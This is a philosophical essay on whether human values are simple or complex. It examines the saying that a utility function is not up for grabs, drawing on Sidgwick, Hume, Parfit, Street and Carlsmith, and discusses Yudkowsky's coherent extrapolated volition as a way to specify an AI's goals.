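The first step is attractive because it is hard to say what is good about a state of affairs that benefits nobody. Critics mostly attack the third step, often with the experience machine, but they can deny each step separately. Someone who thinks a wilderness would be worth preserving even if it never benefited any creature denies the first.

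The philosopher Henry Sidgwick defended a version of the third step in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). He argued that knowledge, beauty and similar goods do not seem valuable apart from any conscious life, and that common sense praises them roughly in proportion to the happiness they produce. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer revived much of his case in 2014. Sidgwick's first point is not enough to establish his conclusion, because a good life might require experience, as Yudkowsky accepts, without consisting only of experience.

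A recent post on a forum for effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do as much good as possible, gives a psychological explanation of why people seem to have many values. *Contra hard moral anti-realism* argues that people ultimately care about valence, meaning how good or bad an experience feels. Because human rationality is limited, people often do better by following rules of thumb that have reliably led to good experience over the long run than by trying to maximise valence directly. Social pressure helps to decide which rules spread, and people then treat these rules as values in their own right. On this view, someone who values a thing other than experience for its own sake has probably mistaken a means for an end. To show how much valence matters, the post offers to bet $2,000 against one dollar that a reader being waterboarded would want it to stop within three minutes.

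He would win the bet, but a pluralist would expect him to, because extreme pain can outweigh everything else a person cares about for three minutes without being the only thing she cares about. And if friendship is only a means because people came to value it for the pleasure it brought, as the explanation implies, then pleasure should be only a means too, since it evolved because it helped animals reproduce. A hedonist can answer that her belief in the value of pleasure does not rest on its origin, since anyone who feels pleasure can tell directly that it is good. That may be right, but many people would say the same about loving someone.

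In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill instead accepted that people desire music, health and virtue for their own sake, and said that these had become parts of their happiness. This keeps a single name for what people value but makes the description longer, because "happiness" now stands for a list. An argument from monism to simple values therefore has to use Sidgwick's version of monism rather than Mill's.

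### Whether simplicity is evidence

Monists can also appeal to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simpler of two theories that fit the evidence equally well. A theory with one basic value seems to explain people's moral judgements more simply than Frankena's long list. Scientists take simplicity seriously. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a survey of 25 Nobel laureates in economics, almost all of whom said it played a role in their research.

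One commenter on Dai's post predicted that the intuition in favour of simple values would not survive a better understanding of how human psychology makes some things seem simple when they are not, and of how the usual arguments for Occam's razor apply to facts but not to values. Huemer's *When Is Parsimony a Virtue?* (2009) gives some support to the second point. Huemer examined four explanations of why economical theories do better in empirical science, and found that none extended naturally to the debates over whether everything is physical and whether abstract objects exist. He concluded that in typical philosophical contexts, having fewer kinds of thing in a theory is no evidence that it is true. His examples were not about value, but a monist who relies on the razor has to say which explanation works better in ethics than it did in those debates.

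She might say that moral intuitions are like noisy measurements. A scientist who draws a smooth curve through scattered points, without hitting every one, often predicts the next point better, because some of the scatter is error. Similarly, a simple principle that conflicts with a few intuitions might be closer to the moral truth than a complicated one that fits them all. But this argument requires a moral truth for the intuitions to measure. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks why people who think there is no such truth, and that ethics ends wherever their own reflection ends, should still fit curves like scientists. If the intuitions are simply what a person cares about, a principle that conflicts with some of them leaves out things that person cares about.

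So the strength of this appeal to simplicity depends on moral realism, the view that there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks. Most LessWrong writers who defend complexity reject realism, but most philosophers favour it. In a 2009 survey, 56.3% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 27.7% towards anti-realism. A repeat of the survey in 2020 found about 62% and 26%. But realism does not imply that the moral facts are simple. Ross, for example, was a realist and a pluralist.

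People can also want simple principles for reasons unrelated to evidence. *future proof ethics*, an essay on the same forum, looks for an ethical system that later generations will not regard as badly mistaken. Its leading candidate applies a few fundamental principles consistently, aims at the greatest good for the greatest number, and counts every being that can feel pleasure or suffer. The essay admits that the results are uncomfortable and does not fully endorse them. One reason to prefer principles is that case-by-case judgements can carry the prejudices of their time. But several principles that look completely certain contradict one another when applied to infinite worlds, so at least one of them must be false.

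### What a simple theory leaves open

Even a committed utilitarian would have to settle a good deal before she could give her theory to a machine. A commenter on Dai's post listed some of the questions, and different answers lead to very different futures:

- **What counts as pleasure?** It is doubtful that storing a reward number ten times as large makes a program's existence ten times as valuable. If someone gradually removed the memory and intelligence from a mind that mattered, the theory would also have to say how quickly its moral importance declined.
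- **How should duplicates count?** If two computers run exactly the same blissful experience, there may be twice as much pleasure as with one, or only the same amount. On the second view, a galaxy full of identical happy minds is worth no more than one of them.
- **Should one maximise the total or the average?** A billion people with a welfare of 10 each have a total of 10 billion. Twenty billion people with a welfare of 1 each have twice the total but a tenth of the average.
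- **What about infinite worlds?** Suppose a world contains infinitely many people with a welfare of +1 and infinitely many with −1. Counting them alternately gives running totals of 1, 0, 1, 0, and so on. Counting two happy people for each unhappy one gives 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4, 3, which grows without limit, although the people are the same.

Dai replied that this argument would make every precise set of values complex. It would not show that human values are much more complex than those of a machine that maximises pleasure, which is what the evolutionary argument was supposed to show. The commenter agreed and said he was more confident that all values are complex than that the evolutionary argument is sound.

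However, a theory can leave many questions open and still be short once someone has answered them. Suppose there are 20 open questions, each with two possible answers, and no answer settles any other question. The theory then has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, complete versions. Given the list of questions, 20 bits can specify any one of them, which is less than a computer normally uses to store three letters of text. But a programmer who chose the answers at random would have less than one chance in a million of choosing the version she would endorse on reflection. If she had an independent 90% chance of answering each question correctly, she would have about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of getting all 20 right. With a 99% chance on each, she would have about an 82% chance.

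The example supports the monist on the definition of complexity, because a theory with 20 extra bits is still simple, but it supports her opponents on what to do. *Complexity of value* suggests that if the right goal were scarcely harder to encode than the goal of making diamonds, it might not be very hard to build a nice AI. That would be true only if the builders knew which short goal was right. *Occam's Razor*, another LessWrong essay, explains that the more complex an explanation is, the more evidence one needs just to find it among the alternatives. Here the programmer needs 20 bits of evidence about what she would endorse, and a preference for simple theories doesn't provide that evidence.

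The example also favours the monist, because it leaves out the length of the questions and of a usable definition of pleasure. The same essay warns that the length of an English sentence is a poor measure of complexity, and cites Robert Heinlein's joke that the simplest explanation of anything is that the lady down the street is a witch. "Maximise pleasure" is short partly because the listener already knows what pleasure is.

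Dai answered part of this by suggesting that a person with no intuition about some question, such as how to count duplicates, might be indifferent to the answer rather than uncertain about it. Any answer would then do, and the question could be removed from the list. If five of the 20 questions were removed, a programmer who was 90% reliable on each of the remaining 15 would have about a 21% chance of getting them all right. But it is hard to be indifferent about duplicates once you see that the answer decides whether a galaxy of happy copies is worth more than a single mind.

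The practical dispute was about whether anyone should try to write the goal by hand. The main alternative was coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, and then act on that. If values are as complex as the evolutionary argument suggests, writing them by hand is hopeless. But Dai thought that if they are simple, someone might find the answer within a few decades and program it in, so a convinced utilitarian could reasonably spend her time working out the exact form of her theory. The commenter who had listed the open questions replied that many utilitarians had worked on them for 60 years without producing a theory precise enough to program into a machine. Dai answered that utilitarians had had little reason to try until recently, that some of the problems were new, and that science might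 help to identify pleasure and pain. The commenter still thought that a utilitarian who was even slightly unsure about many of the questions should want a machine to extrapolate at least her own values before acting on them.

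## The case that a utility function is not open to choice

A person who likes the idea of simple values could decide to value only pleasure from now on, without finding out whether reflection would lead her to that view. The saying that the utility function is not up for grabs is a warning against decisions like this, though an early use of it comes from an argument about gambling.

### An early use of the saying

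Yudkowsky used the phrase on 31 January 2008 in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, a post about a game with two boxes. An open box contains $1,000. A closed box contains either a million dollars or nothing, and the player can take both boxes or only the closed one. Before she chooses, a superintelligence called Omega predicts her choice and puts the million in the closed box only if it expects her to leave the open one. Omega has been right about all 100 previous players. Yudkowsky says that most decision theorists recommend taking both boxes, since the choice cannot affect what is already inside them. But players who take both get only $1,000, compared with a million for those who take only the closed box.

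Yudkowsky thinks that if a theory of rational choice reliably leaves its followers poorer, they should change the theory. He thinks it would be absurd to solve the problem by deciding to prefer $1,000 to a million. He accuses the philosopher Vann McGee of asking for something similar. McGee had argued that a rational agent's utility function must have an upper limit, because otherwise she will accept a series of bets that is certain to lose.

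Yudkowsky explains the bets in *Trust in Bayes*, an earlier post. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands tails, and the stakes are in units of utility:

| Bet | Agent loses | Agent wins | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 if the first tails is on toss 1 | 3 if it is on toss 2 | −0.5 + 0.75 = 0.25 |
| 2 | 4 if the first tails is on toss 2 | 9 if it is on toss 3 | −1 + 1.125 = 0.125 |
| 3 | 10 if the first tails is on toss 3 | 21 if it is on toss 4 | −1.25 + 1.3125 = 0.0625 |

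The series continues this way forever. The agent accepts every bet because each has a positive expected gain. If the first tails comes on toss 3, she wins 9 from bet 2 and loses 10 on bet 3. Whenever the first tails comes, she ends up 1 unit worse off. The stakes grow without limit, so nobody could offer the whole series to an agent whose utility function has a ceiling.

Yudkowsky replied that he loves life without limit and would not change that to suit a theory. He would accept a huge but finite number of the bets, for a positive expected gain, and then stop. He added that a ceiling on utility would not solve the problem. Suppose an agent's utility cannot exceed 1, and someone offers her 0.5 today, 0.75 if she waits until tomorrow, 0.875 if she waits another day, and so on. Waiting one more day always looks worthwhile, but she gets nothing if she never stops waiting.

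Neel Krishnaswami, who had sent Yudkowsky McGee's paper, objected that the ordinary methods of decision theory work only if the expected value of a series of bets equals the sum of the expected values of the individual bets. This can fail with an unbounded utility function, so an agent who has one cannot insist that those methods are still valid. Krishnaswami is right that such values have this drawback, but Yudkowsky was willing to give up the usual methods for infinite series of bets. He thought that when a person's values conflict with a theory of choice, the theory should change.

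This assumes that he is right about his own values, and his evidence for that is weaker than he thought. He says that for no number N would he prefer an 80.0001% chance of living N years to an 80% chance of living for ever plus a 0.0001% chance of living a googolplex years. He infers that his utility function has no ceiling. But a function that gave N years a utility of N/(N + 1), and living for ever a utility of 2, would produce the same preference without exceeding 2. A commenter on *Trust in Bayes* suggested a better condition, which is that for any amount of fun a person could have for certain, she would prefer a 50% chance of some larger amount and a 50% chance of none. The larger amount must then have more than twice the utility of the certain one, and since this holds for every amount, utility can have no ceiling. The commenter thought that his own utility function did have one.

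### The wiki entry and its exceptions

Zack M. Davis created the LessWrong entry for the saying in 2009. He first introduced the phrase with "Concisely," as if summing up his own paragraph, then changed this to "Hence the saying." On 22 October 2009, another user complained that the page did not link to any blog posts. Davis added some links and said the idea belonged with others in Yudkowsky's writing, such as the principle that rationalists should win. Yudkowsky had used the phrase 21 months earlier, but that does not prove he coined it.

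According to the entry, decision theory is meant to help people win and does not specify what counts as winning. In Davis's version, the one exception was a person who thought she wanted something logically contradictory. For example, a man might want everyone in his town, including himself, to earn more than the town's average. Once he sees that this is impossible, he has to want something else.

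Nesov replaced Davis's exception with the current ones, for error about what one wants and for inconsistency. In his note on the edit, he explained that beliefs about goals can be inaccurate as well as senseless. The new exceptions cover many more mistakes. Suppose a student believes she wants to be a surgeon for its own sake, then realises during training that she only wanted to please her father. Nesov's exception for error covers her, but Davis's would not have, because becoming a surgeon is possible.

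Both of Nesov's exceptions are about what a person *thought* she wanted. The entry has no exception for actual wants that are costly, unusual or cruel. It also assumes that people want something definite and that their beliefs about what they want can be right or wrong.

### Why a utility function is like a prior

DanielLC wrote on the LessWrong discussion page that people can choose their values but not their conclusions. Nesov replied by comparing a utility function to a prior, a comparison that is part of the problem statement.

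Suppose two doctors see the same test result, which is three times as likely if the patient has a certain disease as if the patient does not. The first doctor starts with odds of 1 to 9 that the patient has the disease, a probability of 10%. After the test, the odds are 3 to 9, or 25%. The second doctor starts with even odds and ends with 3 to 1, or 75%. If the first doctor wanted to be 75% confident, she could pretend to have started with even odds, but her confidence would then reflect her wishes and not what she knew about the patient.

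The utility function is more like the odds the doctor starts with than the conclusion she reaches, which is what DanielLC compared it to. An agent combines its utility function with its beliefs to work out what to do, just as the doctor combines her starting odds with the test result to work out what to believe. An agent that changes its utility function to get the decision it would like makes the same mistake as the doctor.

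Nesov did not say why an agent could not choose a new starting point, but one argument is that she needs some way to compare utility functions before she can choose between them. If she uses her present utility function, she will judge each alternative by how much of what she now wants it would bring about. A woman who expects to save 100 people from malaria over her career would refuse a pill that made her care only about collecting stamps, even if she were certain to be a happy collector. Her present values give her a reason to keep them. If the agent compares the alternatives in some other way, and really would choose by it, then that way of comparing them was part of her utility function all along.

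Under this argument, she could still have reason to change her values. If someone promised to save 200 other people in return for her taking the pill, her present values would favor taking it. The argument relies on defining her utility function as whatever she would ultimately choose by, so it cannot show that she has one.

The analogy is imperfect because evidence can make up for a bad prior. After ten independent results like the first, the doctors' odds would be 6,561 to 1 and 59,049 to 1, so both would be almost certain. Evidence about the world does not make people with different terminal values converge in this way. Many philosophers also think that some priors are unreasonable before any evidence comes in. They would say that someone who starts out convinced that the future will be the opposite of the past has made a mistake, even if she updates perfectly. If they are right, a prior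 can be criticized even though it is part of the problem statement, and the same may be true of a utility function.

### Hume on reason and desire

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that ultimate ends cannot be criticised as irrational. He held that reason discovers what is true and false, but a passion, which for him includes any desire, does not represent the world as being a certain way. A man's anger no more represents something than his being over five feet tall does. So a passion cannot be false, and reason cannot oppose it. Hume concluded that reason is "the slave of the passions," and that it is not against reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger.

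Hume allowed two kinds of mistake, but they differ from Nesov's. A person may desire something because she falsely believes that it exists, or she may choose the wrong means to what she wants. Even then, he thought, her judgement is unreasonable, not her passion. He came close to Nesov's first exception when he observed that some passions are so calm that people mistake them for reason. But he did not require desires to be consistent, as decision theory does, and said it was not contrary to reason for a person to prefer what she admits is her lesser good to her greater one.

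A critic can reply that some desires are not much like being tall. A woman who wants to preserve a forest usually thinks it is worth preserving, and she could be wrong about that. Hume would say her thought only expresses her desire. This dispute matters to the wiki entry because the entry moves from a claim about decision theory to a claim about "rationality in and of itself". Hardly anyone disputes that decision theory doesn't determine which ends people should have. Extending that claim to rationality requires Hume's premise, or something like it, and philosophers still disagree about that.

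### Stigler and Becker on tastes

Economists have their own version of the saying. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* ("There Is No Disputing About Tastes", 1977), George Stigler and Gary Becker argued that tastes are like the Rocky Mountains, in that they will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. On this view, economists should explain changes in behaviour by looking for changes in prices and incomes. Stigler and Becker contrasted this with the usual reading of the proverb, that tastes differ and change unpredictably, so an economist who has traced behaviour to tastes can explain it no further.

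For example, people who listen to a lot of good music often come to want more of it, which looks like a change of taste. Stigler and Becker said that listening builds a skill. Suppose a beginner needs an hour to get as much appreciation from music as an experienced listener gets in 20 minutes. Because the experienced listener needs less time, she may seek more appreciation, for the same reason that people buy more of a good when its price falls.

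Stigler and Becker recommended a way to do research and did not claim to have proved that tastes never change. Hill (2008), in *The Rationality of Preference Construction (and the Irrationality of Rational Choice)*, says that economists' assumption of fixed preferences has always had opponents. She treats "fixed" and "exogenous" preferences as the same thing for her purposes. But exogenous preferences could still change from year to year, because treating them as exogenous only means taking them as given without explaining where they came from. Nesov's analogy requires only that an agent take her values as given when she decides what to do, not that everyone have the same values or that a person keep hers for life. Evidence that advertising or upbringing changes what people want is therefore a problem for Stigler and Becker, but it does not show that anyone should change her own values to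 reach a convenient conclusion.

### Selfishness and strange goals

An agent's own preferences may be about someone else, so acting on them does not in itself make her selfish. People sometimes overlook this when they argue that rational agents must be selfish because everyone acts on her own preferences. Hausman (2011), a philosopher of economics, criticises attempts to define preferences in terms of self-interest.

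Yudkowsky makes a related complaint in *The True Prisoner's Dilemma*. Teachers ask students to pretend that the prisoners in the dilemma are completely selfish, and he thinks people cannot really do this. In the usual story, the police hold two partners in crime separately, and each is facing a year in prison. A prisoner who testifies takes a year off her own sentence and adds two years to her partner's. Testifying shortens her sentence whatever her partner does, but if both testify, they each serve two years instead of the one they would have served if both had stayed silent.

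Suppose one prisoner cares more than half as much about each year of her partner's sentence as about a year of her own. Testifying would save her one year and cost her partner two, which is a net loss by her own values, so she will stay silent whatever her partner does. Decision theory is compatible with her kindness, and it recommends a different choice for her than for a selfish prisoner because she wants something different. A commenter who teaches game theory pointed out that the numbers in such a problem should already reflect everything a player cares about, including what happens to the other player. He said most students misunderstand this no matter how often they hear it.

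Yudkowsky's own version has no selfish players. Four billion people have a fatal disease, and the only cure is a substance that a paperclip maximiser from another universe wants for making paperclips. These are the possible results:

| | Maximiser cooperates | Maximiser defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans cooperate** | 2 billion people saved, 2 paperclips | Nobody saved, 3 paperclips |
| **Humans defect** | 3 billion people saved, no paperclips | 1 billion people saved, 1 paperclip |

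Each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The dilemma comes from the conflict between their two goals, so the players do not have to be selfish. The humans deciding may only want to save strangers and still face it.

The example also shows why a strange goal need not be a reasoning error. The maximiser would let two billion more people die for one extra paperclip. It may know exactly how many will die and how much they will suffer, and its plans for making paperclips may be perfect. Yudkowsky says that it should obviously let the humans have all of the substance, but that it maximises paperclips instead of doing what it should. One commenter objected to applying the word "should" to such a machine at all. Yudkowsky and the commenter can still agree that nobody could persuade the machine by pointing out a mistake in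 its reasoning.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls described a man who is clever enough to make his living by solving mathematical problems but enjoys nothing except counting blades of grass in parks and on lawns. Rawls accepted that, if this really is the man's nature, a good life for him is built around counting grass. Most of us would first suspect that the man was ill, or mistaken about what he enjoys. That suspicion is reasonable because we know a lot about what people are usually like, and it falls under Nesov's first exception. A strange goal can be evidence that someone has misunderstood what he wants, but if he has not, then according to the saying there is no further error to find.

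### Pain on future Tuesdays

The philosopher Derek Parfit thought some preferences are irrational even if they involve no such misunderstanding. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagined a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about those on a future Tuesday. He would choose a very painful operation next Tuesday over a much less painful one on Wednesday. He knows the pain will be just as bad on Tuesday and that he will be the one who feels it. When Tuesday comes, he will mind it as much as anyone would. Parfit thought this man was clearly irrational, because the day of the week is no reason to prefer agony.

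On any given day, the man's preferences can satisfy all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Suppose the Tuesday operation would cause 10 units of pain and the Wednesday operation 1 unit. On Monday, he assigns the Tuesday operation a disutility of 0 and the Wednesday operation a disutility of 1, and he consistently prefers the option with less disutility.

His preferences do conflict over the week. On Monday, he would pay to move his operation from Wednesday to Tuesday, and on Tuesday morning he would pay to move it back. A hospital that allowed both changes could collect two fees and leave him with his original appointment. So someone who agrees with Hume about ends can still say that the man defeats his own plans. But this does not fully explain why he seems irrational, because he seems just as irrational if the hospital allows no changes.

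Sharon Street replied to Parfit in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). She holds that a person's reasons depend on what that person values, so a fully coherent man who did not care about future Tuesdays would not be mistaken. She thinks this is easier to accept when we imagine him in detail. If an ordinary man said he did not care about next Tuesday, we would suspect that he had failed to imagine the pain or had some odd belief about Tuesdays, either of which would make him wrong by his own standards. Someone with no such confusion would be very unlike anyone we have met, so our reactions to ordinary people may be a poor guide to him.

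The man would be coherent over the whole week if he did not mind pain on Tuesdays, even while feeling it. Some patients on morphine say they still feel pain but it no longer bothers them. A man who felt this way about Tuesdays would be odd, but he would not obviously be irrational to choose the Tuesday operation.

Parfit's man, however, will be in agony on Tuesday and will desperately want it to stop. Parfit would say that this gives him a reason on Monday to avoid it, whether or not he cares on Monday. Street has to deny this, and many readers will find her denial hard to accept, including some who agree that a paperclip maximiser makes no mistake. If Parfit is right about this case, rationality requires more of people's ends than consistency. But this requirement only rules out an arbitrary exception in how a man treats his own suffering. It does not settle whether he should care only about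 pleasure or about friendship and truth as well. To show that he should care only about pleasure, a reformer would need Parfit's broader view that some things are worth wanting whatever anyone wants, and would then have to show that pleasure is the only such thing.

### People without a settled utility function

All of this applies most easily to an agent with a definite utility function, and people do not have one. *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful* accepts that an extremely complicated utility function could in principle model a person's preferences, but questions whether it is useful to think about people this way. Utility functions suit AI design better, because designers want a machine to be predictable and have stable preferences.

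In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked people to choose between a bet with a high chance of a small win and a bet with a low chance of a large one. Many chose the likely win but then set a higher selling price on the other bet. If someone's choices and prices rank two bets differently, it is not clear which ranking belongs in Nesov's problem statement.

The saying can survive this objection if we restate it without utility functions, as the claim that wanting a conclusion to be true is no reason to change what one values. A mother may not consistently rank her daughter's welfare against everything else she cares about, but wanting a tidier moral theory still gives her no reason to stop loving her daughter.

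People can also misuse the saying. *Against utility functions* is most concerned with people who think they know their own utility function and draw bizarre conclusions from it. Suppose a man announces that he values only the total amount of pleasure, then feels horror when he works out what this implies. He might decide that the horror is a temptation to change his utility function and that he must resist it. But he may never have had the utility function he announced, and Nesov's first exception allows him to treat his horror as evidence of that.

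The saying also does not apply to people who are choosing a utility function for something else. A hospital board, for example, can decide how a program should weigh a patient's comfort against a longer life without betraying a utility function the board already has. The AI textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents* points out that people affected by a public decision often have no utility function in common. It recommends stating the utilities openly, so that people can argue about whether they are appropriate, and checking how much the decision changes when the utilities do.

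A single person can be in a similar position. Suppose a graduate cannot decide between medicine and music, and no amount of information would settle it, because she neither prefers one nor is exactly indifferent between them. If she decides to care more about music from now on, she does not give up any preference she had before. DanielLC's objection is right about cases like hers. How far the saying applies to a person depends on how many of their values are already settled.

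## The view that values are partly made by reflection

The graduate torn between medicine and music has no settled preference to protect, and Carlsmith suspects that much of what people value is like this. He contrasts people with a paperclip maximiser whose goal is written in one place in its code, so its programmers could make it far cleverer and then check that the goal had not changed. In people, beliefs, desires and habits of thought are tangled together, so nobody can improve the rest of a person's mind while keeping their values fixed.

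A popular answer is that a person's endorsed values are what count, meaning the values an idealised version of her would hold. The idealised person differs from an ordinary expert. An expert on bridges can be wrong about whether a bridge will stand, but the idealised person cannot be wrong about what is valuable for the real one, because on this view her attitudes are what make it valuable. So no independent fact shows which way of idealising someone is right. Carlsmith had treated the view as his best guess about the nature of value, but he came to doubt that it could give people a single authoritative answer. If it cannot, a person who reflects is partly making her values as well as discovering them.

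### Choosing an idealised self

Some desires are easy to correct with facts. In one of Carlsmith's examples, Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, but the puppy is a robot that feels nothing. He would stop caring about its happiness if he knew. Harriet's case is harder because she wants her co-worker to suffer and also wishes she did not want that. More facts may leave her with both attitudes, so she would need another way to decide between them. Most people would side with her wish to be kinder, but Carlsmith asks why a desire should have more authority just because it is about another desire.

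If we idealise someone in the obvious way, by giving her all the relevant information, her resulting values may depend on the order in which she receives it. She might end up with different values if she read a certain novel before a certain experience rather than after it, even if she eventually learned everything either way. Some information also changes people in ways that are hard to classify. Suppose a novel contains no false statements or bad arguments but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist can predict that if she read it, she would think it had improved her understanding, but this does not settle whether she should read it.

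A mind that knew all the facts might need a brain the size of a galaxy. Carlsmith imagines such a descendant of himself, who wants to fill the world with tiny machines computing something no human can understand, and who says it would be a terrible mistake to create a world of happy puppies instead. Carlsmith cannot tell whether this being has seen something precious or has just become an alien. Hume's view raises a more general difficulty. If he was right that a person cannot work out what to want for its own sake from the facts she knows now, then learning the rest of the facts will not let her work it out either.

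She could use whichever procedure she favours today, but she may be torn between procedures, just as the graduate is torn between careers. She may also discover that the procedure she trusts would eliminate something she loves, which would be a reason to doubt that procedure. She could let her idealised self choose the procedure, but she needs a procedure to find out who that self is. It also isn't enough that the self who comes out of a procedure approves of it. If someone brainwashed her into caring only about paperclips, she would probably be glad of it, because it led to more paperclips.

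Reasonable procedures for reflection may still all converge on the same answers. Even if they don't, Carlsmith thinks they would agree about a good deal. Hardly any plausible version of him would want to spend his life eating bricks, so doing that now would be a mistake. This agreement limits the extent to which reflection can create values, so the uncertainty is mostly about choices between futures that each have some merit.

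One might argue that people should act as though the procedures converge, because they lose nothing if the procedures don't, since every result is then as good as any other. One of Carlsmith's readers replied that this holds only for people with few firm convictions. Someone who already cares deeply about preventing suffering could lose that concern by deferring to a procedure whose result is partly arbitrary.

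Carlsmith concludes that at some point a person has to choose what to be, and that no hypothetical self can do this for her. One of his friends was distressed that the friend's own idealised self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith thought the friend could simply reject that self, even if every idealisation procedure led to it. He admits he has not worked out how such a choice could be more than arbitrary.

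### Two people with the same values

In the 2011 LessWrong discussion of Dai's post, a commenter noted that reflection might lead him and Dai to very different values. If they could keep modifying their own minds, he would begin by strengthening his safeguards against simpler values, while Dai would begin by weakening his. Dai agreed and added that they could diverge just by thinking, since people start with different intuitions about how to resolve conflicts between their intuitions.

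Suppose Ana and Ben both value pleasure, friendship, knowledge and variety. They know the same facts and agree on how strong the case is for keeping each value. Pleasure scores 10, friendship 4, knowledge 3 and variety 2. Each of the last three gains an extra point for each of the other two that they still hold, because these values support one another. Friends make learning more worthwhile, for example. The starting scores are therefore 6 for friendship, 5 for knowledge and 4 for variety.

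Ana worries about losing things she cares about, so her first step is to adopt a rule that she will give up a value only if its score is below 3. She keeps all four. Ben worries about clinging to old habits, so he first adopts a rule that he will give up any value with a score below 5. His scores then change as follows:

| | Friendship | Knowledge | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| **At the start** | 6 | 5 | 4 |
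| **After he gives up variety** | 5 | 4 | – |
| **After he gives up knowledge** | 4 | – | – |

Ben then gives up friendship as well and values only pleasure. If he had set his limit at 4 instead of 5, he would have kept everything.

Both have now reached an equilibrium and approve of how they got there. Ana is glad of her rule because it saved her friendships, and Ben is glad of his because friendships would have distracted him from pleasure. Neither has made a mistake about the facts or broken their own rule.

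A defender of fixed utility functions can reasonably say that Ana and Ben had different values all along, because their attitudes to simplicity were part of what they valued. But another woman might not have decided whether to begin like Ana or like Ben, and might choose differently depending on the weather or what she had for breakfast. She could become either of them, and it is hard to see what in her present values would make one her true self and the other an error.

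The example exaggerates the danger by making each value depend heavily on the others. If friendship had scored 8 on its own, both rules would have preserved it. The discussion on LessWrong produced no evidence about how often people's values depend on each other as much as Ben's do.

### Why reflection should have authority

Ben might wonder why he should sort out his values. Someone who believes in moral facts can say that reflection helps to discover them, but someone who doesn't needs another reason. Carlsmith examines two common ones.

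The first is that some people just like their values to be consistent. For example, many people find these three claims plausible, though they cannot all be true: it is wrong to let a nearby child drown to save an expensive suit, it is fine to buy the suit instead of donating the money to save a distant child, and there is no morally important difference between the two cases.

Carlsmith says that treating consistency as only a matter of taste misunderstands it, because nobody can choose a contradictory policy. Nobody can both buy a suit and not buy it, or blame everyone who lets a child die for a suit while not blaming some of them. So even a person who does not care about consistency cannot keep all three.

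A taste for order might matter more when a person's preferences can actually lack order, as circular preferences do. But then she has to weigh it against everything else she wants. Suppose she can make her preferences transitive only by accepting that an enormous population of barely happy lizards would be better than a small utopia. Carlsmith doubts that a fondness for tidy preferences should outweigh the loss of a utopia, since it seems a weak reason compared with suffering, joy and death.

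The other reason is that a person with circular preferences is open to a money pump. Carlsmith used to like this argument but now thinks it proves less than its supporters claim. Such a person can usually protect herself by choosing one option in advance and refusing further trades. More importantly, to remove the circle she would have to give up a preference she really holds, and she may mind that more than losing a dollar.

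He does think there are better arguments for transitivity. Suppose a woman prefers apples to oranges, oranges to pears, pears to grapes, and grapes to apples. One lottery gives her an even chance of apples or pears, and another gives her an even chance of oranges or grapes. A very plausible rule for comparing lotteries ranks the first above the second, because she prefers apples to oranges and pears to grapes. But it also ranks the second above the first, because she prefers grapes to apples and oranges to pears. Like the money pump, this argument does not show which preference she should change.

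People who say that the utility function is not up for grabs ought to be uneasy about the money pump argument. Using it to urge a person to acquire a consistent utility function means urging her to change her values, and she has no utility function yet by which to judge whether the change would be worthwhile. Carlsmith thinks that appeals to a person's "values on reflection" often hide the same problem by assuming that the utility function is already inside her, like a tree in a seed. He objects to these particular defences but still thinks moral philosophy is worth doing.

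### Coherent extrapolated volition

The most ambitious attempt to use idealised values is coherent extrapolated volition, which Dai and his commenter discussed as an alternative to writing an AI's goal by hand. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with a man called Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B. Someone who wants to help Fred should give him box B, or at least tell him where the diamond is. Yudkowsky distinguishes Fred's decision, which is to ask for box A, from his volition, which is what he would want if he knew better.

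The AI would extend this to everyone. It would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together, and were closer to the people they wish they were. It would then act on those wishes where they agreed.

The plan starts from people's existing values, including their opinions about which of their desires should count. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve. He says Steve is dangerous, but his real reason is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If the AI predicts that a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the murder, it should leave that desire out. In Harriet's case, the AI should side with her wish to be kinder because that is the person she wants to be.

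The plan also allows for moral growth. Many people once considered slavery normal, and Yudkowsky suspects that later generations will judge some common practice of today to be as bad. An AI that permanently enforced today's values could prevent people from ever discovering such mistakes, so he wanted the AI to look far enough ahead to find them.

The further the AI extrapolates people's values, the harder it is to tell growth from corruption. Yudkowsky considers letting the programmers, or a specially chosen judge, review the result before the AI acts. He points out that many people in 1800 would have been horrified by America in 2000, and that even most abolitionists would have recoiled from marriages between black and white people. So horror at the result would not prove that anything had gone wrong. It would still be some evidence, since people would presumably also be horrified if the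 AI had made a mistake.

He describes three ways in which a volition can be hard to use:

- **Spread** means that it is unpredictable or could turn out in several ways.
- **Muddle** means that it contradicts itself, as when a man would complain if he got a banana and would also complain if he did not.
- **Distance** measures how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as she is now.

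The woman who could become either Ana or Ben has a lot of spread. This spread is within one person, so the AI cannot remove it by counting votes. Yudkowsky thinks uncertainty about what kind of person to become can affect millions of later decisions. He proposes that the AI leave open the choices people have not yet made, and that it stop safely instead of guessing if the uncertainty is too great. He accepts that enough spread would make the plan unworkable.

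He also suggests that the AI should be more willing to prevent things than to bring them about. If there were an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody can understand now, that might be a good reason to stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but it would be a poor reason to fill everyone's life with them. Later in the document, he doubts whether such rules belong in the AI's initial design, because they could make early mistakes harder to correct.

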